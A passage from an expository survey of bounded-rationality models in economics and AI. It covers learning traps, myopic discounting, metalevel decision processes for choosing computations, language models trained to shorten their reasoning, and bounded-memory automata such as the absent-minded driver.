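| The same, for the wealthiest fifth | 10–20 cents | 15 cents | 4 cents |
| Fall in spending when unemployment benefits run out | 10.7% | 9.8% | 0.01% |

Ilut and Valchev chose κ to produce the 15 cents, so that match is not evidence for the model. They did not fit κ to the share of households without savings or to the fall in spending, so those results are more impressive.

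The households' initial beliefs are correct on average, and their signals are unbiased. The systematic errors come from feedback between their actions and their circumstances. If their actions didn't affect which situations they faced, individual households could still be wrong for years, but their errors would cancel out across the population. Ilut and Valchev also tried a noise model in which households know the best action but find it costly to carry out precisely. In that model, households' errors also average out, and there are no learning traps.

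The model also gives policymakers a reason not to treat mistakes as fixed. When a stimulus payment makes households feel their situation is unusual, they reconsider their habits, and average spending out of an extra dollar falls from 30 cents to 22 cents.

### Adding experience

The households in this model learn only by thinking. Ilut and Valchev left out learning from results because a pleasant year reveals little about whether a lifetime plan is good. They later return to the problem in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024), using a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards.

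The unknown is now Q(a, s), the total value of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. Each period's experience gives the agent a free signal about Q. Suppose the agent received a utility of 3 yesterday, estimates that its position today is worth 50, and multiplies future value by 0.96. Yesterday's action was worth about 3 + 0.96 × 50 = 51. If the agent had estimated 55, it should lower that estimate.

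Experience gives the agent information only about actions it has taken. Thinking can give it information about the others, but at a cost. The agent combines both kinds of signal using Bayes's rule, so it relies more on whichever is more precise.

This agent has a reason to experiment, since it may learn from trying something new. Ilut and Valchev require its choices to be more random the more uncertain it is about Q. The result is Boltzmann choice based on its current estimates of Q, with a β that depends on what the agent knows. As its uncertainty falls, it has less reason to experiment and its choices become less random. If thinking were free, it would learn Q perfectly and always take the best action. The 2024 paper sets out the framework without simulating an economy, so it has no results to compare with the earlier ones.

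### Impatience from imperfect foresight

People often choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, and economists usually explain this as a preference for the present. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show that an agent who cares equally about every date can behave the same way if it finds the distant future hard to imagine.

The agent estimates the value u of a future reward by simulating it mentally. This gives an unbiased signal, and the variance of its noise grows in proportion to the delay t. The agent combines the signal with a prior, which has mean μ and describes rewards of that kind in general. On average, its estimate is

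μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

and k is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the prior. This is the same updating rule as in Ilut and Valchev's model. With k = 0.1 and t = 10, the noise has the same variance as the prior, so D(t) is one half. If μ is zero, a reward ten periods away looks half as valuable as it is.

D(t) is a hyperbolic discount function, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. It can reverse the agent's preference between two rewards as both move further away. Suppose k = 0.1 and μ = 0, and the agent chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that arrives ten periods later. If the smaller reward is available now, the agent values them on average at 10 and 7.5, and usually takes the smaller. If both are 30 periods further away, the average values are 2.5 and 3, and it usually prefers the larger.

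A person with a self-control problem who foresaw this might pay to commit to the larger reward in advance. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would not, because it expects to see the options more clearly later. They point out that few people buy commitment devices, and that experiments have mostly found only weak demand for them.

Strictly, the agent discounts towards the average for that kind of event, not towards zero. For example, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. The driver would lose 2 units of utility by steering around it and 4 by hitting it, but only 1 by hitting a typical pothole. If the prior has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, the driver expects on average to lose 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 by hitting it, which is less than 2, and so doesn't steer around it. Similarly, a reward that is slightly worse than average looks better the further away it is.

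A researcher who believed the discounting was a real preference could fit a standard statistical model to the agent's choices and recover D(t) exactly. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher would have to change how well people can foresee the outcome. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided an unpleasant task between now and later. Those who had an hour to think before deciding chose more patiently. Monkeys in another study seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. A fixed preference for the present would not explain either result. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) find evidence that the complexity of such choices would make people look like hyperbolic discounters even if they weren't.

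How to help people who act impatiently depends on why they do it. A patient plan may go against their wishes if they really prefer the present, but if they have failed to foresee the consequences, better information would lead them to choose that plan themselves.

### Which computation produces the signal?

An obvious objection to these models as theories of thinking is that none of them specifies the calculation that produces the signal. In Ilut and Valchev's model, the household thinks and receives a number centred on the right answer, but the model doesn't describe how the household arrived at it.

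Ilut and Valchev chose this deliberately. In a 2019 presentation, *Imperfect Problem Solving*, they already described the model as "agnostic about particular deliberation process". People might imagine the outcomes of a few plans and pick the best, or use a rule of thumb. Many methods give a more accurate answer with more effort, and Ilut and Valchev want results that depend only on this property. Their learning traps support this choice well, since they need little more than an agent that stops thinking once it feels confident.

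Ergin and Sarver have a different defence, which also applies to Lipman's model. Their formula only summarises what the person does, and they show that adding further layers, such as thinking about how much to think, would make no difference to an observer who sees only the rankings. Ilut and Valchev cannot rely on this defence as fully, because they mean their model to describe a psychological process. Their agent has to know how uncertain it is before it decides whether to think, and they accept that it would be paradoxical if finding this out also took effortful thinking. They assume that a feeling of confidence comes with the first intuition without extra effort, and cite experiments in which people whose first answer felt less right were more likely to think again.

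The defence is weaker when the method of reasoning affects the direction of the error. A household that only plans two years ahead will neglect its retirement no matter how often it thinks. Signals with independent noise around the right answer cannot represent this. Ilut and Valchev show that they can add biases to the signals, but knowing the method would help a modeller choose which biases to add. The model also cannot predict which of two problems people will find harder, because the modeller has to estimate κ from their behaviour.

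Gabaix and Laibson specify the computation more fully in an extension of their model. A future event has N components, and the agent has time to simulate only n of them, so on average it responds to a fraction n/N of the event's true value. Suppose there are 20 components, simulating one of them t periods ahead takes t steps, and the agent has time for 100 steps. It can then simulate all 20 components at a delay of 5 periods, 10 at a delay of 10 and 5 at a delay of 20, so its discount weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

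These weights depend on how the cost of simulation grows with the delay. If the cost is the same at every delay, all future rewards get the same reduced weight. If it grows exponentially, the agent can look like a conventional exponential discounter. Gabaix and Laibson have no evidence yet on which cost function is right. The hyperbolic shape depends on the cost function, but their general claim that poor foresight looks like impatience does not.

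## Choosing which computations to run

In most of the economists' models, the agent decides how hard to think but not what to calculate. AI researchers had to address what to calculate, because a program that plays chess or Go has time to examine only some lines of play. They treat choosing the next calculation as a decision problem of its own. J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed this in 1968, Good as a way to control the search in a chess program, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory about twenty years later. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) gave the problem the form that most later work has used.

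### Beliefs as states, computations as actions

A game-playing program has an object-level decision to make, which is what move to play, and a metalevel decision, which is what to compute first. Hay and colleagues model the metelevel decision as a Markov decision process. This is like a POMDP except that the agent always knows which state it is in. In a metalevel Markov decision process:

- a state is what the agent believes after the computations it has run so far;
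- an action is either one more computation or "stop and act";
- a computation moves the agent to a new belief, and the probability of each new belief is the probability that the agent currently gives to the result that would produce it;
- each computation costs c, and stopping pays the expected value of whichever action now looks best.

If N is the number of computations that the agent runs before it stops, a policy is worth

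E[ max_i μ_i − cN ]

where μ_i is the expected value of action i given all the results.

A POMDP underlies this process. Its hidden state consists of the true value of every action and the result of every computation the agent could run. This state never changes. Running a computation reveals one part of it, and stopping gives a reward equal to the true value of the chosen action. A standard way to solve a POMDP is to treat the belief state as the state, which here gives the metalevel process above. Hay and colleagues describe their model as a "belief-state MDP".

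In the box problem, the hidden state records what the box holds and what the exact computation would output, and the two always agree. One of the two hidden states is an impossible world. The same mathematics applies to a program that plays Go by simulating random games, but modelling it doesn't require impossible worlds, because the result of its next simulation is actually random.

### The value of a computation

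Russell and Wefald's rule is to run the computation with the highest value, and to stop when none has a positive value. As Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, report it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from running it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations this involves. If the agent will act immediately afterwards, the value is

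E[ max_a E(U(a) | b′) ] − max_a E(U(a) | b) − cost

where b is the agent's belief now, b′ is its belief after the computation, and U(a) is the value of action a.

In the box problem, working out the answer is worth as much as hearing it from the friend. The agent should pay up to $40 for an exact computation and up to $20 for a rough one that is right 80% of the time.

The agent may also combine computations. Suppose the exact computation costs $25 and the rough one costs $5, and running the rough one twice would give the same answer both times.

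| Plan | Average winnings | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cash at once | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Rough computation only | $120 | $5 | $115 |
| Exact computation only | $140 | $25 | $115 |
| Rough, then exact if the rough answer is "full" | $132 | $16 | $116 |

The last plan is best because, after a rough answer of "empty", the box is so unlikely to be full that checking is not worth $25. An agent that had to decide in advance how much to think could not use this plan.

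### When to stop

Under the simplest rule, called myopic, the agent assumes that its next computation will be its last and runs it only if it would then be worth its cost. This rule often stops too early. Suppose the agent can run only spot checks that are right three times in five and make independent errors. If one check reports "full", the probability of a full box rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which makes the box worth exactly $100. One check alone therefore can't improve the decision, so a myopic agent won't pay anything for it. But if a second check also reports "full", the probability rises to 0.6 and the box is worth $120. An agent that runs a second check only when the first reports "full", and takes the box only when both do, wins $4.80 more on average before paying for the checks. It runs 1.48 checks on average, so the plan is worthwhile whenever a check costs less than about $3.24.

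Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule never keeps computing when the best policy would stop.

They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. With the box, perfect information is worth $40, so at $1 each the agent should run no more than 40 on average. On a particular occasion it may run many more. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between an action that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. It can simulate the second action, and its beliefs depend only on the number of successes minus failures. If simulations are cheap enough, it should continue as long as this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, so the agent can spend more on the decision than the decision was worth. This isn't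 a mistake, because the money already spent is gone and the next few simulations are still worth their price.

The best computation to run can also depend on the value of an option it doesn't examine. In another of their examples, action A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and action B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with even odds. Examining either action reveals its value but subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. The agent also has a third option of known value. If that option is worth 0, the agent should examine A first, for an expected net reward of 1.05 compared with 1.01 for starting with B. If it is worth 0.9, the agent should examine B first, for 1.18 compared with 1.11. Examining B is more useful in this case because the third option is now better than B if B turns out to be worth 0.25. So a rule that scores each computation using only the action it concerns cannot be optimal.

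### What a better method is worth

Sometimes what an agent lacks is a good way of finding the answer. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, model an agent that chooses a program to run, a single-player version of their games between players who must compute. The agent may be unsure what a program will output, how long it will take and whether its answer will be right. All of this goes into the state of the world, so some states are impossible worlds. The value of computational information is then

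E[ max_M E(u_M | q) ] − max_M E(u_M)

where u_M is the payoff from running program M, including its running cost, and q is what the agent learns before choosing a program. This is the ordinary formula for the value of information, with programs in place of actions.

In the main example, a safe holds a secret worth a million dollars. Its combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2^20 combinations, about a million. Someone offers to sell it the first 20 digits. These contain no information about the secret, so they would be worthless if the agent could only guess at the secret. But knowing them leaves only 2^20 combinations, so the agent can try them all and be sure of opening the safe. Without them, its chance is about one in a million, worth roughly $1, so the digits are worth almost the full million.

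In another example, an agent is asked whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000 and passing earns $1. If someone picked the number at random, always answering "not prime" earns about $925 on average, because fewer than 4% of numbers in this range are prime. A reliable algorithm therefore adds only about $75. If primes and non-primes are equally likely and the agent has no useful test, it will pass and earn $1, so the algorithm adds $999.

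It also matters whether the agent picks its program before or after seeing the number. For any single number, either a program that just prints "prime" or one that just prints "not prime" gives the right answer in one step. An agent that has seen the number can run either program, but it doesn't know which is right. If the agent has to pick beforehand, it needs a program that works for every number, and there may be no fast one.

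Halpern and Pass use the effort of processing information to explain several well-known biases. Older Harvard professors, who already had a health plan, were less likely to switch to a new plan than newly hired professors were to choose one. If comparing plans takes effort, someone who is fairly happy with their plan has less reason to compare them. People also give too much weight to early evidence, as an agent would if it stopped reading once another item was no longer worth the effort. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can reach opposite conclusions when given the same evidence, because one stops reading before the evidence starts to favor the other conclusion.

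These explanations assume that the agent can judge the value of further thought. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that it takes computation to calculate the probabilities involved, such as the probability that a program will halt in 10,000 steps.

### Deciding how to decide

Choosing which computations to run leads to a regress. If finding the best action is too hard for an agent, it seems inconsistent to assume that the agent finds the best way to search for one, which is usually harder. Adding a choice of how to pick the search method only moves the problem up a level. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that a modeller can follow the regress to its end and find a consistent model there.

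He starts by claiming that people always choose what seems best to them. A person who chooses poorly must have misperceived the options, since otherwise the choice would be a whim that no theory could predict. So the modeller needs to describe how the options look to the agent, including the option of thinking more.

Let D_0 be the agent's set of actions and S_0 a set of states that represents its uncertainty about which action is best. Some of these states may be impossible worlds. A computation is a function from states to words in some language, such as strings of 0s and 1s. When the agent runs one, it sees the word and rules out every state that would have produced a different word. In the box problem, the exact computation produces "yes" in the state "full" and "no" in the state "empty". A decision procedure is a tree. At each node, the agent either takes an action or runs a computation,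 and each computation has a branch for every possible word that specifies what to do next.

Let D_1 be the set of all procedures that the agent can build from computations about S_0. The agent may be unsure about these procedures too. It may not know how long a calculation will take, or whether its calculator can handle the numbers. The modeller adds states to represent this uncertainty, which gives a larger set S_1. The agent can also investigate these new questions, for example by buying a book of algorithms, which gives a larger set of procedures, D_2. This process repeats, and it is complete only if it reaches a fixed point, where the states cover all the agent's uncertainty about its options and the options include every available way of reducing that uncertainty.

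Going through D_n for every whole number n is generally not enough. A procedure could run a computation about the original states, then one about the states added at the first level, then one about those added at the second, and so on. The agent could follow this procedure once all the levels are in place, but it doesn't belong to any D_n because it eventually uses a computation from a higher level. Ruling out procedures that run forever doesn't solve the problem. A two-step procedure can also fall outside every D_n if its first computation has infinitely many possible results and each result leads to a computation from a different level.

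Lipman therefore continues past the whole numbers using the ordinals, which include a first infinite number, one after that, and so on. He pools everything from the finite levels, adds the new procedures and the new uncertainty, and repeats the process at higher levels. The process eventually stops because a single procedure can generate only a limited number of different sequences of results, and this limit depends on the number of words in the language. Lipman picks a level so high that no collection of lower levels whose size is within this limit can reach up to it. Any procedure available there draws on too few lower levels to need them all, so it already belonged to one of them. The regress ends at this level because nothing new appears.

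The proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels a single computation can draw on. Without it, the agent could sort the states in every possible way. There are always more ways to sort a set of states than there are states, so the options would keep outnumbering the states meant to describe them.

Only the modeller goes through these levels. The agent just picks the option that looks best from the final set. Lipman concludes that we can consistently assume a boundedly rational agent uses the "optimal" decision procedure.

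But "optimal" here means only that the procedure looks best to the agent, whose view of its options may be badly wrong. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the final set of options and states, or how an agent's perceptions depend on the problem. Lipman takes the perceptions as given and says that explaining them is an important and difficult problem. The explanation would have to cover how a problem is laid out. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice that the second is always better than the first, but may miss this if the better one is in row 20,000.

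The result therefore answers the inconsistency objection but gives little support to any particular model in which thinking uses resources. A metalevel decision process usually depends on much stronger assumptions than Lipman's, namely that the agent has sensible probabilities for the result of each computation, knows what resources each one uses, and follows the best policy without using any resources to find it.

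### Approximating the best policy

A program that chooses its own computations has to account for the computation that choosing requires. In the route-planning task described below, a person moves between only 17 places, but the corresponding metalevel process has more than four billion belief states. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* that the running time of earlier methods for finding good planning strategies grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

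The myopic rule is an approximation that takes little computation. Hay and colleagues improve on it with a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations but assumes they will all concern the same action. In simulated problems with 25 actions, the blinkered rule clearly outperformed the other rules they tried.

Hay and colleagues also tested a simpler rule based on the value of information in the game of Go. Go programs of the time often used a method called UCT, which chose simulations the way a gambler might choose among several slot machines. A gambler should soon avoid a bad machine because playing it loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one and may be worthwhile if it could change the decision. The slot-machine method also has no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues changed how a Go program chose simulations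 at the first move of its search, and let it save unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version.

Callaway and colleagues train a program to value computations. The information from a computation is normally worth at least what it would be if the agent stopped right afterwards, and at most as much as learning everything. The program estimates this value as a weighted average of quantities like these and finds good weights by trial and error. In a test where an agent had to decide when to stop gathering evidence and make a yes-or-no prediction, the learned rule scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy and, on average, 20% above the myopic rule. Most of the computation needed for choosing is done in training, which happens once, before the agent has any decision to make.

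Consul and colleagues split larger problems in two, so the agent first chooses a destination and then plans a route to it. They taught the resulting strategies to people, who then did significantly better on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead. Strategies from earlier methods did not help people with these problems.

### Watching people plan

Planning is usually hidden, but Consul and colleagues describe a task, Mouselab-MDP, that makes it visible. Participants choose a route through a map with a hidden gain or loss at each location. They can click on a location to reveal its value, but they lose money or time with each click. Each click represents one computation, and setting off represents the decision to stop computing and act.

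Psychologists used this task to compare people with the best metalevel policy. In their first experiment, 95 people each planned 25 three-step routes. Every location was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, and each click caused a three-second delay. Participants earned 0.9 points less per route than the best policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking would have. Of their clicks, 82% were on a route that looked best at the time, compared with 52% for random clicking and 75% to 100% for the best policy, depending on the penalty per click.

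A habit of following up the most promising route would explain much of this, so in a second experiment, with 298 people, the researchers varied where the large gains and losses could be. The best policy was to check the start of each route when these were all at the first step, and to follow one route to its end when they were all at the last step. Participants changed their strategy to suit each case, which no single habit explains.

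In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere on the map. When the largest values were at the far end, they tended to look there first, as the best policy does. When the values were the same size everywhere, they still worked forwards from the start. For 92% of their clicks, they had already revealed the previous location, compared with 76% for the best policy. This preference only slightly reduced their performance.

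The best policy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of known rules of thumb in seven of eight settings across the experiments. However, people gave too little weight to the leading route's advantage over the next best when deciding whether to stop, and the model fitted individual clicks only with random error added. The task also lets people reveal values by clicking instead of working them out. A click always gives the right value, which then stays on the screen, whereas someone planning in their head may miscalculate or forget. The results are therefore good evidence that people choose sensibly which information to look up, but weaker evidence about how they choose what to think about.

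### Decoys

Another group of experiments appears to show people choosing irrationally. In one, participants saw two kinds of evidence about each of three suspects and had to decide which suspect had probably committed a crime. Two suspects, the target and the competitor, were equally likely to be guilty, but one kind of evidence was stronger against the target and the other was stronger against the competitor. When both kinds were weaker against the third suspect, the decoy, than against the target, people chose the target more often than the competitor, which psychologists call the attraction effect. People also favoured the target when it was a compromise between the other two, and favoured the competitor when the target and the decoy were very similar.

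Chen, Chang and Howes argue in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* that the decoy, which seems irrelevant to the choice between the other two options, is useful to someone who can't calculate exactly. Suppose that three options are equally likely to be the best, and the agent then learns that the first is better than the third. The probability that the first is the best rises from one third to two thirds, while the second's stays at one third. This inference misleads people in the experiments, where the target and competitor are equally good by design, but it would help in most other choices.

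Chen and colleagues turn this into a POMDP. The hidden state is the true probability and prize of each of three gambles. The agent can calculate the expected value of a gamble, compare two gambles on probability or prize, or make its choice. Each calculation or comparison lowers the agent's score and may be wrong. The agent scores 1 for choosing the best gamble and −1 for choosing either of the others. It learned a policy over about three million training steps on randomly generated gambles, and nobody programmed it to respond to decoys.

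The trained agent showed all three effects. It earned more reward than a version that could calculate but not compare options, so comparing was worthwhile even though it produced the apparent bias. When computation carried a larger penalty, the agent gathered less information and the attraction effect shrank, as context effects in people do under time pressure.

This is fairly weak evidence about people. Chen and colleagues recruited no new participants. They compared the agent with published data and adjusted its noise and costs until its behaviour showed the same pattern. Depending on these settings, the model's attraction effect ranges from zero to more than 0.43, compared with averages of 0.17 and 0.14 in two human experiments. They matched those experiments by setting the calculation noise at 4 for one and 0.5 for the other. The model does make a prediction that could prove wrong. On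 decoy problems, the agent calculates the value of all three gambles before comparing prizes, while several psychologists hold that people mostly compare and seldom calculate.

### Language models that decide how long to reason

Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, but every word takes computing time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason at length only when it helps. They scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability the model gave the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above that question's average. They repeated this five times.

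Like this method, STaR trains a model on its own successful reasoning, but it ignores length. On questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, a model with 3 billion parameters used 23% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models write) than with STaR, and one with 8 billion used 32% fewer. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 50% compared with 47% for the smaller model and 64% compared with 62% for the larger one. Both models shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones.

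Unlike Russell and Wefald's value of computation, the score uses the correct answer, which an agent doesn't have when it decides whether to think. The trained model has learned from past cases when more reasoning tends to be worthwhile, much as Callaway and colleagues' program learned its weights. The model doesn't estimate the value of its next step.

A model's initial choice of approach may matter as much as when it stops. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a finding that models' performance falls by nearly 20% when they start with a poor approach, and that checking their work afterwards rarely fixes this. They propose that a model should judge how hard a problem is and choose a strategy before it writes anything, as psychologists believe people do, but they have not yet tested this.

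## Limited memory as a failure to observe the past

An agent can forget what it has worked out. The POMDP agents described earlier never do, because their belief state summarizes everything they have seen. But a probability can take infinitely many values, and an agent with a small memory can represent only a few of them, so it cannot distinguish some of its possible histories. Its past is then a hidden state that it observes only through what it has kept in memory.

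The usual model of such an agent is a finite automaton. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) defines an automaton by a finite set of states Q, a starting state, sets of possible inputs and outputs, an output function f and a transition function g. In state q, the automaton takes the action f(q), and after an input i it moves to state g(q, i). Its size is the number of states in Q. Game theorists also use automata to model players in repeated games.

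An automaton's memory state is a garbling of its full history, so forgetting cannot help a single agent on average, but it can make the agent's best behaviour look irrational.

### Deciding with five memory states

*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003; revised as Wilson, 2014) works out how an agent with N memory states should use a long series of evidence. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) traces the approach to Hellman and Cover (1970).

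In Wilson's simplest case, the world is in one of two equally likely states, H or L, and never changes. Each signal points to the true state with probability ρ. Before each signal, the series ends with a small probability η, and when it ends the agent must say which state is true. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals of each kind, and after a long series it would almost certainly be right.

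Wilson proves that when N is at least 3 and η is close to zero, the memory states of the best automaton form a line. The automaton starts in the middle and moves one step up after a signal for H or one step down after a signal for L. Once it reaches either end, a contrary signal moves it back with only a small probability.

The agent has the best information in the end states, so it wants to be in one of them when the series stops. If it never left, though, an end state would tell it only which end it had reached first. By leaving rarely, it spends almost all its time at the ends but can still correct a mistake. Suppose that signals are right 60% of the time and the agent has five memory states. As η approaches zero, its chance of a correct decision depends on how it behaves at the ends:

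| Behaviour in the end states | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Leaves after every contrary signal | 73% |
| Never leaves | 69% |
| Leaves very rarely | 84% |

The last figure comes from Wilson's formula for the best automaton, 1/(1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1)). The agent has to leave at random because leaving after every hundredth contrary signal would require counting them, and it has no spare memory for that.

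### Biases from a small memory

Over a short series, this agent looks biased. Wilson gives the example of two people reading the same four studies on whether capital punishment deters crime. One starts in memory state 2, weakly doubting that it does, and the other in state 4, weakly believing it. The studies point to L, H, H and L, where H means that it deters crime and L that it doesn't. The first person drops to state 1 after one study and will probably stay there. The second drops to state 3, climbs to state 5 and will probably ignore the last study. In that case, with ρ = 0.6, their probabilities for H move from 0.31 and 0.69 to 0.16 and 0.84, although the evidence was evenly balanced. Lord, Ross and Lepper found a similar polarisation in 1979, when 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read the same studies.

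Both people judge correctly what their memory state means. Over the long run, H is true 84% of the time when such an agent ends in state 5. They look biased only to someone who remembers all four studies.

The same automaton is overconfident after a little evidence and underconfident after a lot. One signal for H raises its belief in H from 0.5 to 0.69, although the signal alone justifies only 0.6. No amount of evidence can raise that belief above 0.84. If signals vary in strength, the automaton ignores all but the strongest in each direction.

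Halpern and Pass's agent also gives too much weight to early evidence, because it stops reading when further evidence is not worth the effort. But Wilson's agent occasionally leaves an end state, so the latest signals matter most in a long enough series. An experimenter could use this difference to tell the two explanations apart.

One weakness of Wilson's model as an account of the 1979 experiment is that a student who can remember four studies can count them. The model fits better if people remember their opinion as one of a few levels and forget the evidence behind it. The model also requires people to expect a long wait before anything depends on their opinion, which Wilson considers reasonable for capital punishment.

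A small memory need not harm an agent that decides for itself when to stop. In Hay and colleagues' example from the previous section, the agent simulates an action until successes and failures differ by two, and it needs only five memory states to follow this policy exactly. Chatterjee and Hu (2021) study when an automaton can match Bayesian analysis in problems of this kind. They find that when it cannot, a satisfactory rule ignores some information and some small differences between environments.

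### A world that changes

Holding on to an opinion does more harm if the truth can change. In *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012) model an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is zero, and a risky one, whose payoff is positive when the world is in a good state and negative when it is in a bad state. The world switches between these states with a small probability each round. The agent never sees its payoffs, and it gets a signal about the state of the world only in rounds when it takes the risky action.

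Their automaton has states numbered from 0 to N. It takes the safe action in state 0 and the risky action in all the others. From state 0, it moves to state 1 with a fixed probability, to find out whether conditions have improved. In the other states, it may move up one state after a strong good signal and down one after a strong bad signal, and it ignores weak signals. Unlike Wilson's agent, it should not linger in its end states, because it has to detect when the world changes.

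An agent that always knew the true state of the world would take the risk only in good rounds. Half of all rounds are good, so if taking the risk in one yields 1, the agent would average 0.5 per round. Halpern and colleagues prove that their automaton gets arbitrarily close to this average as its number of states grows, provided that the world changes rarely enough. In a later review, *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2018), they report simulations in which taking the risk in a bad round loses 1 and the world changes once in a thousand rounds on average. An automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4 per round, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15. An agent that always took the risk, or chose at random, would average zero.

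The automaton also behaves somewhat like people. Erev, Ert and Roth ran a contest to predict how people choose between safe and risky options. The winning model combined three behaviours, which were trying the other option now and then, repeating the last choice, and sometimes switching to whatever a small sample of past results favoured. Halpern and colleagues' automaton does all three, and they describe the match as qualitative. It is modest evidence, since many other sensible strategies would also combine these behaviours.

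### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver in a bar who is planning the way home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and a driver who reaches one will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

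Imperfect recall means that an agent loses information it once had. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the cause need not be a bad memory. A driver at the 17th exit may remember every intersection so far perfectly and still fail to infer that this is the 17th. The same model covers both forgetting and failing to infer, because in each case the driver doesn't know which exit this is.

The agent in the row of four squares, in the first section, also saw places that looked alike, but it could narrow down its position by keeping track of its moves. The driver cannot do this, and must follow the same rule at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and never exiting is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

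4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The driver should therefore randomize independently at each exit. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "never exit" gives an expected payoff of at most 1.

Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice without knowing it. Otherwise the expected payoff is linear in each probability, so either 0 or 1 is at least as good as any value in between. Here the same p applies at both exits, so the expected payoff contains a p² term.

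The driver randomises because of the memory limit. A driver who could store one bit recording whether an exit had gone by would get home every time and have no reason to randomise. For a driver without that bit, the best amount of randomness depends on the payoffs. If the motel were worth nothing, the driver should continue half the time, as in the version in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

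A noise model could reproduce the two-thirds figure but would not explain it. A Boltzmann chooser who compares "never exit", worth 1, with "always exit", worth 0, continues two thirds of the time if β is 0.69. If every payoff were ten times as large, the same chooser would continue 99.9% of the time, but the driver's best plan would still be to continue two thirds of the time.

### Changing the plan at an exit

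Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and has decided never to exit. When the driver reaches an exit, it seems equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. But the driver has learned nothing, because they already knew in the bar that they would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

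It persists if the driver can randomise. Under the plan p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so any given exit is the first with probability 0.6. If the driver now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This expected payoff is greatest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who followed p = 1/3 from the start would average only 1. Rubinstein shows that p = 4/9 is the only plan the driver would keep after such a review. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the original plan's.

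Exiting looks better in the review because the review averages over arrivals at exits instead of over trips, so every trip that gets past the first exit counts twice. Grove and Halpern noticed a related oddity. The driver would accept a payoff of 4/3 to give up the trip while still in the bar, but would refuse the same offer at an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what happens there, and should treat behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, exiting here is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Gilboa reached the same answer by treating the driver as two agents, either of whom may have to act first, and Halpern by assuming that the driver reconsiders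 only at the first exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They accept that each of these assumptions removes the conflict, but see no reason why rationality should require any of them. People can often decide now what they will do later. Some poor plans also pass Aumann and colleagues' test. Suppose someone chooses a password, L or R, and must later repeat it without remembering it. Repeating L correctly pays 1, repeating R correctly pays 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. Planning to use L both times passes the test, because changing only one of the two choices would lead to a mismatch.

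Much depends on whether the driver could remember a new plan, which the model does not specify, as Rubinstein notes. If the driver would forget a revision made at one exit before reaching the next, Aumann and colleagues' assumption is the natural one. If the revision would last, the driver can change both choices, and the conflict remains. In either case, p = 2/3 is still the best rule to fix in advance, which is all that someone designing an automaton needs. The conflict does not arise in Wilson's model, since she proves that her agent never has a reason to depart from the best plan.

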